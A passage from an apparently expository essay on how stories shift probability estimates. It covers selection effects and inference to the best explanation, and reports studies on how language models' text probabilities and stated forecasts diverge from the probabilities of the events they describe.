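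How probable each story was before the evidence still matters, as it did for the village wells. But Sullivan (2019), in the law review article *A Likelihood Story*, argues that courts should compare the two sides' accounts by likelihood alone, and proposes that proof beyond reasonable doubt should need a likelihood ratio of at least 10. Sullivan leaves out prior probability for the sake of fairness, since a juror who thinks women are bad drivers would otherwise begin every case about a woman's driving biased against her. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* goes further and favors judging stories without numbers, by their coherence, causality and how much of the evidence they cover. Either rule might suit a trial, but an official deciding whether to close a bridge has no comparable reason to ignore how often bridges fail.

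### Trying until a story works

The engineer told one story. Many tellers try several and keep the one that works, and this changes the value of a success.

Suppose that a single attempt to write a convincing story about an event succeeds 30% of the time if the event will happen and 10% of the time if it won't. If the only attempt succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises a 10% estimate to 25%. Suppose instead that the teller makes twenty attempts. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, if the event will happen and 0.9^20, or about 12.2%, if it won't. At least one attempt therefore succeeds 99.9% of the time if the event will happen and 87.8% of the time if it won't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.14.

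| Attempts | Ratio if at least one worked | Estimate if at least one worked | Estimate if none worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.49 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 11% | 0.07% |

As the teller makes more attempts, a success becomes weaker evidence, while failure on every attempt becomes stronger evidence. Twenty failures in twenty attempts have a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 150 and bring the estimate below one in a thousand.

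The number of successes is much more informative than the fact that there was at least one. We should expect about six successes in twenty if the event is coming and about two if it isn't. Exactly six would raise the estimate from 10% to about 71%. Exactly one would lower it to about 0.3%, even though the teller would still have a convincing story.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that, given whether the event is coming, the attempts are independent. The second assumption is the doubtful one, because a teller who makes twenty attempts usually draws on the same knowledge and the same few ideas each time. If all the attempts succeeded or failed together, twenty would provide exactly as much evidence as one, with a ratio of 3 for success and 0.78 for failure. Real searches will fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Practice also pushes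 the ratio closer to 1, because a teller who learns with each attempt how to make any story convincing will eventually succeed whether or not the event is coming.

### Stories that somebody selected

An advocate usually doesn't mention the attempts that failed. Suppose the teller in the example tried twenty times, succeeded once, and shows the audience only that story. Listeners who think it was the only attempt will put the event's probability at 25%. Listeners who know the teller would try up to twenty times, but not how many attempts worked, should say 11%. Anyone who saw all twenty attempts should say 0.3%.

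People often fail to allow for what they aren't shown. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess. If fewer than three agreed, it also showed one or more of the others. The participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

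Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above 100", and is then shown 110, 110 and 150. The average of the four visible numbers is 125. But the computer has held back two numbers, which must be below 100 and are therefore 70 on average. Including them lowers the best estimate to about 107.

Many participants gave the equivalent of 125. Others corrected for the missing numbers perfectly, and relatively few were consistently in between. A control group that saw 70 or 130, as appropriate, in place of each missing number was much less biased. When Enke made the arithmetic harder, but the missing numbers no harder to work out, more people ignored them. Reminding participants to think about the numbers that weren't on the screen cut the error by about half, which suggests that people mostly hadn't thought of the missing numbers.

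These were numbers on a screen, and an exact rule determined which were left out. Someone listening to an advocate has a harder task, because the advocate won't say how many stories failed, and a failed story has no obvious average value. But the listener can easily copy the reminder by asking how many versions the advocate tried, and whether the advocate would have come forward if none had worked.

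Selection also makes a weak story stronger evidence against the side that offers it. If a skilled advocate with months to search and strong reasons to succeed still offers an unconvincing story, a better one probably doesn't exist. This may partly justify the jurors in the experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen, who were more inclined to convict after a weak defence story than after none. Their inference would be sound if they had reason to think the defence had searched hard and presented its best story.

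### Lovely and likely explanations

Scientists seem to favour good explanations, and they are often right. Philosophers call this way of reasoning *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence.

Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that the "best" explanation could mean the *likeliest*, which is most probably true, or the *loveliest*, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" (a power to cause sleep) is very likely to be correct, but it explains almost nothing. An account of what opium does to nerve cells would give far more understanding, but it could be wrong in many more ways.

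Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. They prefer hypotheses that explain more kinds of phenomena, do so more precisely, specify a mechanism, unify things that had seemed unrelated, or simplify the overall picture. Such hypotheses also tend to have better support. But Lipton sees that this needs defending, and asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" The philosopher David Hume argued that no method of reasoning from past cases to new ones can be justified without circularity, and Lipton answers only that inference to the best explanation is therefore no worse off than its rivals.

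People may confuse the loveliness of an explanation with how easy it is to follow. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that people judge both beauty and truth partly by how easily they process something. A simple explanation can therefore seem more beautiful than a deeper one that takes a month to learn. As an explanation of why opium causes sleep, "dormitive power" is easier to grasp than the chemistry of nerve cells, but it is less lovely.

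Lipton's main example shows how a lovely explanation can deserve belief. In the nineteenth century, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis investigated childbed fever, which was killing women who gave birth in a hospital. One story blamed "epidemic influences" affecting the whole district. This was coherent, but almost all the cases were in one of the hospital's two maternity wards, and an influence on the whole district should have affected both. Semmelweis noticed that medical students examined women in that ward after performing autopsies, and inferred that the students were carrying an infection. When they began disinfecting their hands, the women in the ward stopped catching the fever.

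In terms of likelihood ratios, a difference between the wards is quite probable if the students are spreading the disease and improbable if the cause affects the whole district. On this reading, the explanation is a guide to the truth because it makes the evidence probable, and the understanding it gives is a by-product. Lange, another philosopher, objects that this leaves out the support that explanatory quality can itself give a hypothesis. *Against Inference to the Best Explanation* presents the view of opponents who deny that a theory's success in explaining something is a reason to think it more probable.

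The dispute matters less for forecasts, because the ending of a story about the future hasn't happened and so doesn't yet need explaining. Such a story can gain support only by explaining something already observed. If the engineer's account of how the bridge will fail also explains why one joint has moved four centimetres since spring, the movement supports the account. A novelist's account that explains nothing about the present has no such support, however much understanding it would give if it came true.

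### A mechanism one had overlooked

A story can show a listener a way for an event to happen that had never occurred to them, and the story's likelihood ratio seems to leave this out. Suppose an official responsible for an earth dam has considered only floods and earthquakes, and puts the chance of failure over the next fifty years at 6%. A novelist then describes badgers digging into the embankment, water following their tunnels, and the dam washing out from within. If engineers put the risk from burrowing animals at 3%, the official should raise the estimate to almost 9%, even though the novelist could have written a fluent story about any dam.

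The official is right to do this, and doing so is consistent with the likelihood ratio of 1.02. That ratio measures how much the official can learn from the novelist's success in telling a story, but it was the story's content that changed the official's mind. Bayes' rule assumes that all the possibilities are already under consideration, and the story added a new one. The same thing happened to the doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis until it appeared on a list.

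We can separate the effect of a story's content from the effect of its fluency by stating the content in a plain sentence, such as "Badgers can dig through earth dams." If that sentence would change the official's estimate as much as the novelist's story did, the mechanism accounts for the change. Any additional change from the story comes from the way it was told. The story should not affect the official on a second hearing, or an engineer who already knew about the badgers, because neither learns anything new from it.

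The official can also overcorrect. A careful estimate already includes some probability for routes that nobody has thought of. If the official had put known causes at 6% and added 4% for unknown ones, the badgers would account for 3 of those 4 points, and the total could stay at 10%. Finding one overlooked route might suggest that there are others, which is a reason to raise the allowance for unknown causes. But some overlooked mechanisms make dams safer, such as an unexpected layer of clay that stops a leak, and people don't ask novelists for stories about those.

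People can also check a newly revealed mechanism. Semmelweis tested his idea about the students by making them disinfect their hands. The official can send someone to look for burrows, and also for damp patches on the dam's outer slope if the engineers say burrows would cause them. Finding a line of wet holes would be good evidence for the badgers, and finding a dry slope without burrows would be good evidence against them, whether the idea came from an engineer or a novelist.

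## Language models: the probability of a text and the probability of an event

An engineer may find it easy to describe how corroded bolts could make a bridge fail. A language model also produces some sentences more readily than others, and this ease can be measured. The *text probability* of a sentence is the probability the model gives to that exact string of words, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If text probability rose and fell with the probability of the event described, anyone could use it as a forecast.

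The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on the sentence's length, so it can't be read directly as the probability of the event described. If a sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each one 20%, the sentence's probability is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million, even if it describes something that happens every day. A fifteen-token sentence about the same event, also at 20% per token, would be about 3,000 times less probable. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only a word or two, or average over the tokens, and check whether the likelier event gets the higher number.

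### One coin, three numbers

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that researchers often confuse how frequently people write something, which answer is the best single guess, and how likely the event is. Their example is a model that has to complete a sentence about the next toss of a biased coin, which lands heads 70% of the time.

| Quantity | Value for "heads" |
|---|---|
| How often people write "heads" in such a sentence | Could be 60%, 70% or 90% |
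| How often to answer "heads" in order to be right most often | 100% |
| How often the coin lands heads | 70% |

After the first stage of training, a model's probability for "heads" approximates the first of these numbers. People may write "heads" more often than "tails" for reasons unrelated to this coin. Wagner and Abend cite a study by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues in which models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

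If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always predicts "heads" is right 70% of the time. Predicting "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training that rewards correct predictions therefore pushes the model's probability of answering "heads" towards 100%, although developers usually add a penalty that limits how far the model moves from where it started.

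To convey the 70%, the model has to write the number out, and that answer is also a text with its own probability. If the model gives the answer "70%" a probability of 0.4, the 0.4 measures how often it would write that answer and does not describe the coin.

Wagner and Abend use this distinction to explain a common finding, usually called overconfidence, that the text probabilities of assistants' answers are higher than the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose someone asks for an obscure person's date of birth, and the best candidate has a 30% chance of being right, with every other date less likely. The most accurate policy is to give that date every time, so its text probability should be 100%. The gap between 100% and 30% does not show that anything has gone wrong.

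This is a strong argument against reading text probability as confidence, but a weaker one for trusting the probabilities that models state when asked. Wagner and Abend concede that these stated probabilities are often inaccurate. They think better training can correct them, whereas removing a model's tendency to write "heads" would require different training text or a different training objective.

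The probability of a text can agree with the probability of the event it describes. If a weather station logged "rain" or "dry" every day, and developers trained a model only on those logs, the model's probability for "rain" would match how often it rains there. This requires writers to report every outcome faithfully, and few of the texts that models learn from are written that way.

Experiments with coins confirm that the probability a real model assigns to a text can differ from the probability of the event it describes. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) used sentences that broke off just before the number of heads. The coins in these sentences were, for example, five times as likely to land on heads as on tails. With two such coins, the chance of two heads is 25 in 36, or about 69%.

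In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues gave models either a record of 64 coin tosses or a sentence in which a source reported the coin's chance of landing heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the record from 25% heads to 75% heads raised the probability of "heads" as the next word by about 37 percentage points. The same change in the reported chance raised it by about half a point. When asked how many of the next 100 tosses would land heads, the model gave answers that followed the reported chance and hardly responded to the record.

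The gap was smaller in some larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, the answers followed the record almost perfectly, and the next-word probability also changed with the reported chance. So the gap may shrink as models improve, at least for a coin whose record or reported chance is in the prompt. Li and colleagues couldn't check this in the largest models they studied because they had access only to the answers, not the token probabilities.

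### Why people don't write things as often as they happen

Most of the bananas people eat are yellow, but few people write "yellow banana", because readers assume the color. This habit of leaving out the obvious is a form of *reporting bias*. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), "yellow banana" is a less likely pair of words than "green banana".

Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 bananas are yellow and 50 are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 50% of the green ones. They will write "yellow" about 10 times and "green" 25 times, so about 72% of the colours in the text are green. A model that had learned this text perfectly would give "green" a probability of about 72%. Anyone who knew how often writers mention the colour of a yellow banana and of a green one could work out the true share of green bananas, but the text doesn't contain those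 rates, and collecting more text from the same writers wouldn't help.

Training models on images as well as text can help. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* notes that such models handle colours well, because black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse. They have more trouble with things that captions leave out and that look different each time, such as whether a photograph shows the moments before a game or before an exam.

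Readers also notice when a writer states the obvious. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) describes research in which people who read that John paid the cashier inferred that he might usually shoplift, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention the payment. Language models did not react this way.

News coverage overrepresents events that frighten people. Homicide gets a far larger share of coverage than of deaths, and developers train models partly on news articles. A model that learned to match this coverage exactly would write about murder far more readily than about heart disease. Text also records what people believe. Wagner and Abend cite a survey finding that about 10% of American adults think the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced opinions in proportion would tell about one in ten users who asked that the Earth is flat, although that figure measures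 only how common the belief is.

The same event can also be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the event's probability. Suppose a model completes a report of a coin toss with "tails" 35% of the time, "heads" 30%, "it landed on heads" 25% and "it landed on tails" 10%. The most probable text is "tails", but the two texts that report heads have a total probability of 55%. Researchers can group the wordings by meaning and add up their probabilities, but Wagner and Abend point out that it's unclear where to put an answer like "probably heads". A story about a recession has far more possible wordings, and it describes dozens of events.

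Text probabilities add up to 1 over all possible strings of words, not over all possible outcomes. As a result, they need not follow the conjunction rule for the events that the sentences describe. A local newspaper is more likely to print "A man died after a car hit him" than just "A man died." A model trained on local newspapers could therefore give the first sentence a higher probability, even though the second is true whenever the first is.

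Fiction adds a further distortion, because its events have to serve the plot. When the vicar in a film asks whether anyone objects to the marriage, somebody often does, but this rarely happens at real weddings. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, note that the internet holds innumerable pages about fantastical worlds. The surrounding words often reveal the kind of text, so a model can give an objection a high probability in a screenplay and a low one in a parish newsletter. But many texts, such as a vivid anecdote on a web forum, don't make clear whether they are true.

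### Where text probability matches people's judgments

Text probability nevertheless fits human judgment quite well in some tests. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 beginnings of phrases and gave each one several endings. Fifty people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages across all the phrases were:

| Kind of event | Example | Average rating |
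|---|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday | 4.2 |

Hu and colleagues then measured how probable each ending was in five models, from a small version of GPT-2 to a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In every model, the average probabilities of the four kinds of ending followed the order in the table. Text probability also predicted people's ratings of individual phrases, even after the researchers allowed for how common the words were. Counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the probable endings from the improbable ones, or the improbable from the impossible. The models must therefore have learned more than which words tend to occur together.

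Text probabilities matched people's ratings poorly near the bottom of the scale. People rated nearly all the impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, but the text probabilities of those events varied widely. This matters for rare disasters, where someone may need to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

People seem to have rated how odd each action would be, which is closer to plausibility than to probability. The average rating of 45.6 for things like chilling a drink with snow is far above the share of drinks that anyone chills that way, so the ratings are not event frequencies either. The study is good evidence that text probability tracks plausibility, as we should expect, since the writers of the training text and the raters had much the same sense of what is normal.

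Lepori and colleagues studied models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. They recorded these for pairs of sentences, such as one about a possible event and one about an impossible event, and averaged the differences across pairs. They could then use this average to measure which kind of sentence a new one was closer to, and by how much. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this measure sorted sentences at least as well as text probability did, and sometimes much better.

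They also used each measure to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These are some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to... | People who said it was possible | Predicted from internal representations | Predicted from text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
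| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Lepori and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, but the internal representations also fitted people's answers better across the full set of sentences. It seems that a model can contain fairly good information about what is possible, while its text probabilities mix that information with everything else that affects which words come next. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

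### Parking tickets from explorers and brakes

In most such tests, the possible event is also the typical one, and its words are related to the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated these influences with sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor." They replaced "doctor" with "patient" (possible but unusual), "guest" (possible but unusual, and unrelated to disease), "medication" (impossible but related) or "stamp" (impossible and unrelated). A model passed if it gave the possible sentence a higher text probability than the impossible one.

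All 35 models were *base models*, which have gone through only the first stage of training. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Possible sentence ends in a word like | Impossible sentence ends in a word like | Possible sentence more probable |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% |
| patient | stamp | 97% |
| patient | medication | 79% |
| guest | stamp | 79% |
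| guest | medication | 31% |

In the last comparison, the models gave "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer". Depending on the model, the possible sentence got the higher probability between 17% and 43% of the time in English, and between 22% and 50% in a similar test in Mandarin. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

These figures translate into likelihood ratios. Suppose one of two sentences describes a possible event, and you pick the sentence with the higher text probability. If that choice is right 98% of the time, the ratio is about 50. If it's right 31% of the time, the ratio is about 0.45, so you would do better to pick the other sentence. Text probability is therefore strong evidence when the possible event is also the typical one, and misleading when the possible event is unusual and the impossible one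 suits the topic.

Michaelov and colleagues explain this by topic. Brakes are related to cars and explorers aren't, and since writers usually stay on topic, related words are usually a good guide to what comes next. Larger models did no better. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of ten models of different sizes that its developers saved repeatedly during training. The models improved on the other comparisons as training went on, but none of them ever did better than chance on the hardest one.

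Gemma-2-9B had the lowest English score, 17%, although its internal representations distinguish cleaning a road from cleaning a cloud. Lepori and colleagues included the same English sentences in their tests, and found that internal representations also did better than text probability on sentence pairs designed to mislead. The models' failure on the parking tickets is therefore partly due to using text probability as the measure, and doesn't show that the models lack information about who can issue a ticket.

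The test was limited to 154 pairs of sentences in English and 57 in Mandarin, and in every impossible sentence a lifeless thing did something only a living one can do. Someone could read "by the brake" as the place where the ticket was left, although people who rated the original English sentences found the impossible ones much less plausible. The models date from 2024 or earlier, have at most 14 billion parameters, and had no assistant training. Today's largest models may well do better, but a base model that predicted text perfectly would still follow the habits of the people who wrote that text.

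### When the context calls for something unusual

A more recent study, by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, includes assistants as well as base models. It reuses sentences from earlier reading experiments. In one experiment, people read that Mary is either a boring or a surprising person, and then that she was digging a hole with a shovel or a fork. When they had just learned that Mary is surprising, they read about the fork more easily than about the shovel.

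In the nine versions of Llama and Qwen that Liu and colleagues tested, the text probability of words like "fork" also rose after such an introduction. But the usual word remained more probable on average in every model and in all four kinds of context they tried, including one in which Mary was recounting a dream.

A model can respond to the hint that Mary is surprising and still rank "shovel" first, because there is one usual tool for digging a hole and there are many unusual ones. Suppose it gives "shovel" 10% and spreads the other 90% over sixty unusual tools, from forks to hubcaps, at 1.5% each. An unusual tool is then nine times as likely as a shovel, but "shovel" is still the most probable single word. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation, and when they had models complete the sentences, the completions were more varied if the introduction called Mary surprising. The hospital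 with thirty unrelated ways to lose power has the same structure. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences doesn't give the probability of a whole class of outcomes, which is what a forecaster usually wants to know.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5 and two Qwen models reason in writing and then rate, from 0 to 100, how much they expected each word. The models did rate "fork" above "shovel" when the text called Mary surprising. They did not favour the unusual word when the only hint was that two people were texting each other, which readers take as a sign that the content is worth mentioning.

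### What a model's ease measures

The probability a base model gives a sentence measures how well the sentence fits the model's training texts and the words before it. Further training shifts this probability towards answers that people or automatic checks rated highly. Text probability differs from the probability of an event both before and after this training, but the two are related because people mostly write about things that can happen and mostly prefer correct answers. In these tests, text probability separated ordinary events from absurd ones, but did much less well at separating unusual events from impossible ones. The tests did not ask models to rank several ordinary outcomes by how often they occur.

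The probability a model gives a text can differ from the probability of the event it describes even when all the outcomes are possible, as they usually are in forecasting. Given the opening "Memo, June 2028. The unemployment rate is now", a base model's probabilities for the next words will reflect the figures people put in memos set in the future, and hardly anyone writes such a memo to report that unemployment is still about 4%. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly might well give most of the probability to figures like 10.2%, even if nothing it had learned pointed to a recession.

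If the text began instead with the heading of an official statistical release, the model's probabilities should shift towards ordinary figures, because official releases mostly report ordinary figures. The American economy is the same under either opening, so the shift comes entirely from the kind of document.

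## How stories move the probabilities that language models state

People who want a forecast from an assistant usually ask for a number, the model's *stated probability*. Like people's estimates, this number changes with what the model reads, but recent models avoid some of the errors that people make.

### Two answers that should add up to 100%

Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios for *OptimismBench*, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop thinking of selling online. For each scenario, they asked models for the probability of the good outcome (the student passes) and, in a separate conversation, the probability of the bad one (the student doesn't pass). Exactly one of the two must happen, so the answers should add up to 100%. In one case, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, a total of 92%.

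Cho and Koshiyama ran the test on 16 models from eight developers. The average total ranged from about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 117% for GLM-4.7-flash, and was above 100% for 14 of the models. The error appeared only when a model had to estimate the probability itself. When a scenario stated the rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, the models repeated it and the totals were right.

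They call a total above 100% optimism and a total below 100% pessimism, but the label doesn't fit the measure. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% gets the same score as one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. The separate averages, which they report for six of the models, make the problem clear:

| Model | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | 113% |
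| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | 110% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | 106% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54% | 51% | 105% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | 92% |

Three of the five "optimistic" models in this table rated the bad outcomes as more likely than the good ones. Most of the models tend to give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. The doctors who each judged one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient did the same, but the medical students who judged only two did better than most of these models.

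Assistant training seems to affect the size of the error. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with the assistants developers made from them. After assistant training, the total rose by 15 to 41 points in the Llama family and fell by 6 to 16 points in the Qwen family.

### One added sentence

In another test, Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to each scenario, favourable in one version and unfavourable in the other. For instance, a startup's founder either had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a startup before. The favourable sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and the unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet, the only models in this test.

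A founder's experience is a real reason to expect success, so the shift that Cho and Koshiyama call "narrative susceptibility" may be a reasonable response to evidence. Suppose a model starts at 50% and moves to 63% for the experienced founder and 42.5% for the novice, a gap of 20.5 points. The experienced founder's estimated odds of success are then about 2.3 times the novice's. If experienced founders do have odds that much better, the model's update is correct. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can check whether the estimates are right. The test shows that one sentence of evidence can move an estimate a long way, but it doesn't show whether the way the evidence is told has any effect.

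### The same facts, told well and badly

To isolate fluency, an experiment would have to keep the facts fixed and change only how they are told. Researchers could take ten facts about a small company, some encouraging and some not, and write them up in four ways. The first would be a plain list in random order. The second would be a well-made story that moves towards success and ends with customers renewing their contracts. The third would be a story that moves towards collapse and ends with the cash running low. The fourth would be a clumsy story, grammatical but hard to follow. For each version, the researchers would ask a model for the probability that the company survives and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it fails.

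If a model gave the same estimate for the list and the stories, fluency would have no effect. If the two well-made stories moved its estimate in opposite directions, the difference would come from how they were told, since both contain the same information. Pennington and Hastie's mock trial had nearly this design, and the order of the evidence changed many verdicts.

The hard part is keeping the facts the same in the story and the list. If the story includes the claim that the company lost a customer *because* the founder was ill, the list would have to include that causal claim too, not just the two events. Researchers could also ask people to write down everything they had learned from each version and discard any set where the answers didn't match. Using real companies whose fate became known after the models' training would also show whether the well-told version made the forecasts worse.

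*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of fluency. It compares how far models move their stated probabilities after the same new information, worded either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". But hearsay is weaker evidence than a fact, so a model ought to move less after the second wording, and a difference between the two would not be an effect of fluency.

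### Detail that cannot help

The conjunction rule gives a cleaner test, because no information can justify breaking it. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models ten sets of questions that test it. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no errors, while Claude Haiku 4.5 erred 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. With so few questions, the difference between 0% and 10% may mean little, but all these rates are low.

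The same models did much worse when evidence built up gradually. Suppose a company has one returning customer, then five, then twenty, then a hundred. Its chance of survival should rise at each step. Cho and Koshiyama wrote questions in series of four such steps, asked each step separately and compared neighbouring steps. In English, the estimate moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the comparisons. In three of the models that they tested in ten languages, the rate ranged from 26% to 47%. Answers unrelated to the evidence would move the wrong way about half the time.

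A model can follow the conjunction rule and still misjudge how much each new detail should count. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training teaches a one-step rule more easily than consistent updating over several steps. Some of the reversals may also be noise, because run-to-run variation in a model's answers can easily hide a small update. Either way, anyone who gives a model a long scenario one development at a time has reason to doubt how its stated probability changes.

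### GPT-5 and 553 voters

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task that people had already done. Shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, other researchers had asked people how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states, alone and in combination. Imannezhad and colleagues had GPT-5 answer as each of 553 of these participants, using a prompt that gave the person's age, sex, education and state. Each run had 78 questions, for a total of 43,134 estimates.

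People gave a combination, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, a higher probability than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. The relative difference was larger for the worst kind of error, rating the combination as more probable than *both* of its parts, which occurred in about 22% of human judgments and 0.1% of GPT-5's.

GPT-5's estimates for the two candidates in a single state also added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.4's estimates in OptimismBench totalled 110%, but the difference may come from the set-up. GPT-5 answered the six single-state questions first, and its prompt always included its last seven answers, so after giving Trump 60%, it could subtract to get the other candidate's probability. OptimismBench asked each question in a fresh conversation, so GPT-5.4 couldn't see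 its earlier answers.

The election was also five years old, and GPT-5 had surely read who won, though it was instructed to answer as if the result were unknown. It doesn't seem to have just repeated the result, since it favoured Trump by 10 points in Georgia, which Biden won. Still, this tests whether the probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

### One question at a time

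Someone who asks a chatbot about a scenario sees only one version of the question, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested how much this matters for recent models, following a plan published in advance. One item describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and keeps a list of every bird he has seen. The model then estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and that both are true.

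Jhang asked these questions either in separate conversations or all in one message. The estimate for both facts, relative to the estimate for the unlikely one, was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher with separate questions in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. This would be expected if a visible rule helps models to follow it, though asking everything at once changes other things too. The effect is also smaller than 5 points, which Jhang had set beforehand as the smallest difference of interest. In Sonnet 5.5 and one of the Gemini settings, the average for both facts stayed below the average for the unlikely one even when the questions were separate.

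Earlier models were much more like people here. GPT-3, from 2020, made the Linda error, and Imannezhad and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than human participants. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put ten classic questions about beliefs to models from 2023 and 2024. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and its larger successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten rationally. Newer models may do better partly because the classic questions and their answers are all over the internet, but that can't be the only reason, since Jhang's questions were new.

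### Stories set in the future

If a story can mislead a model, perhaps it can also get something useful out of one. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, had this idea in 2023. The model they used, GPT-4, had training data that stopped in September 2021, so they asked it about the Academy Awards of March 2022. One prompt asked directly which nominee was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times, and GPT-4 named the real winner this often:

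| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

A good part of this large gap comes from refusals. Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 made no prediction in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26%. In the 26 trials that produced one name, it chose Will Smith 19 times, or 73%. The story prompt mostly stopped the model from declining to answer, because a presenter in a scene has to name a winner.

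Naming the favourite every time is the most accurate policy, as with the biased coin, so 100% is not the winner's probability either. There were also only five awards, all from one evening.

Some text about the 2022 Academy Awards may also have leaked into GPT-4's training data. A cutoff date describes the bulk of a model's training text, and later material can get in, for example during assistant training. The ceremony was one of the most discussed in years. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaks by asking about a college basketball tournament and lottery numbers from after the cutoff, and GPT-4 failed on all of them. This rules out wholesale access to the later internet but not a few stray mentions of very famous events. Their inflation forecasts are less likely to reflect leaks. When the prompt asked for a story in which the Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell reads out the monthly figures,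 GPT-4's forecasts were closer to what consumers had expected than to what happened. When the speaker was an unnamed economics professor, the forecasts were poor, though the model's training data was the same. The forecasts got worse when the prompt also mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was true and relevant.

The clean way to avoid leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches, all played after the models' training ended, and compared the forecasts with bookmakers' odds.

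### The story prompt on harder questions

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tried the story prompt again on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, giving the models the same news summaries whichever prompt they got. For the story prompt, the models wrote a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question on the day its answer becomes known. The prompt included a statement that the two are never wrong. Without this statement, models sometimes wrote a scene in which the experts sighed over a failed prediction.

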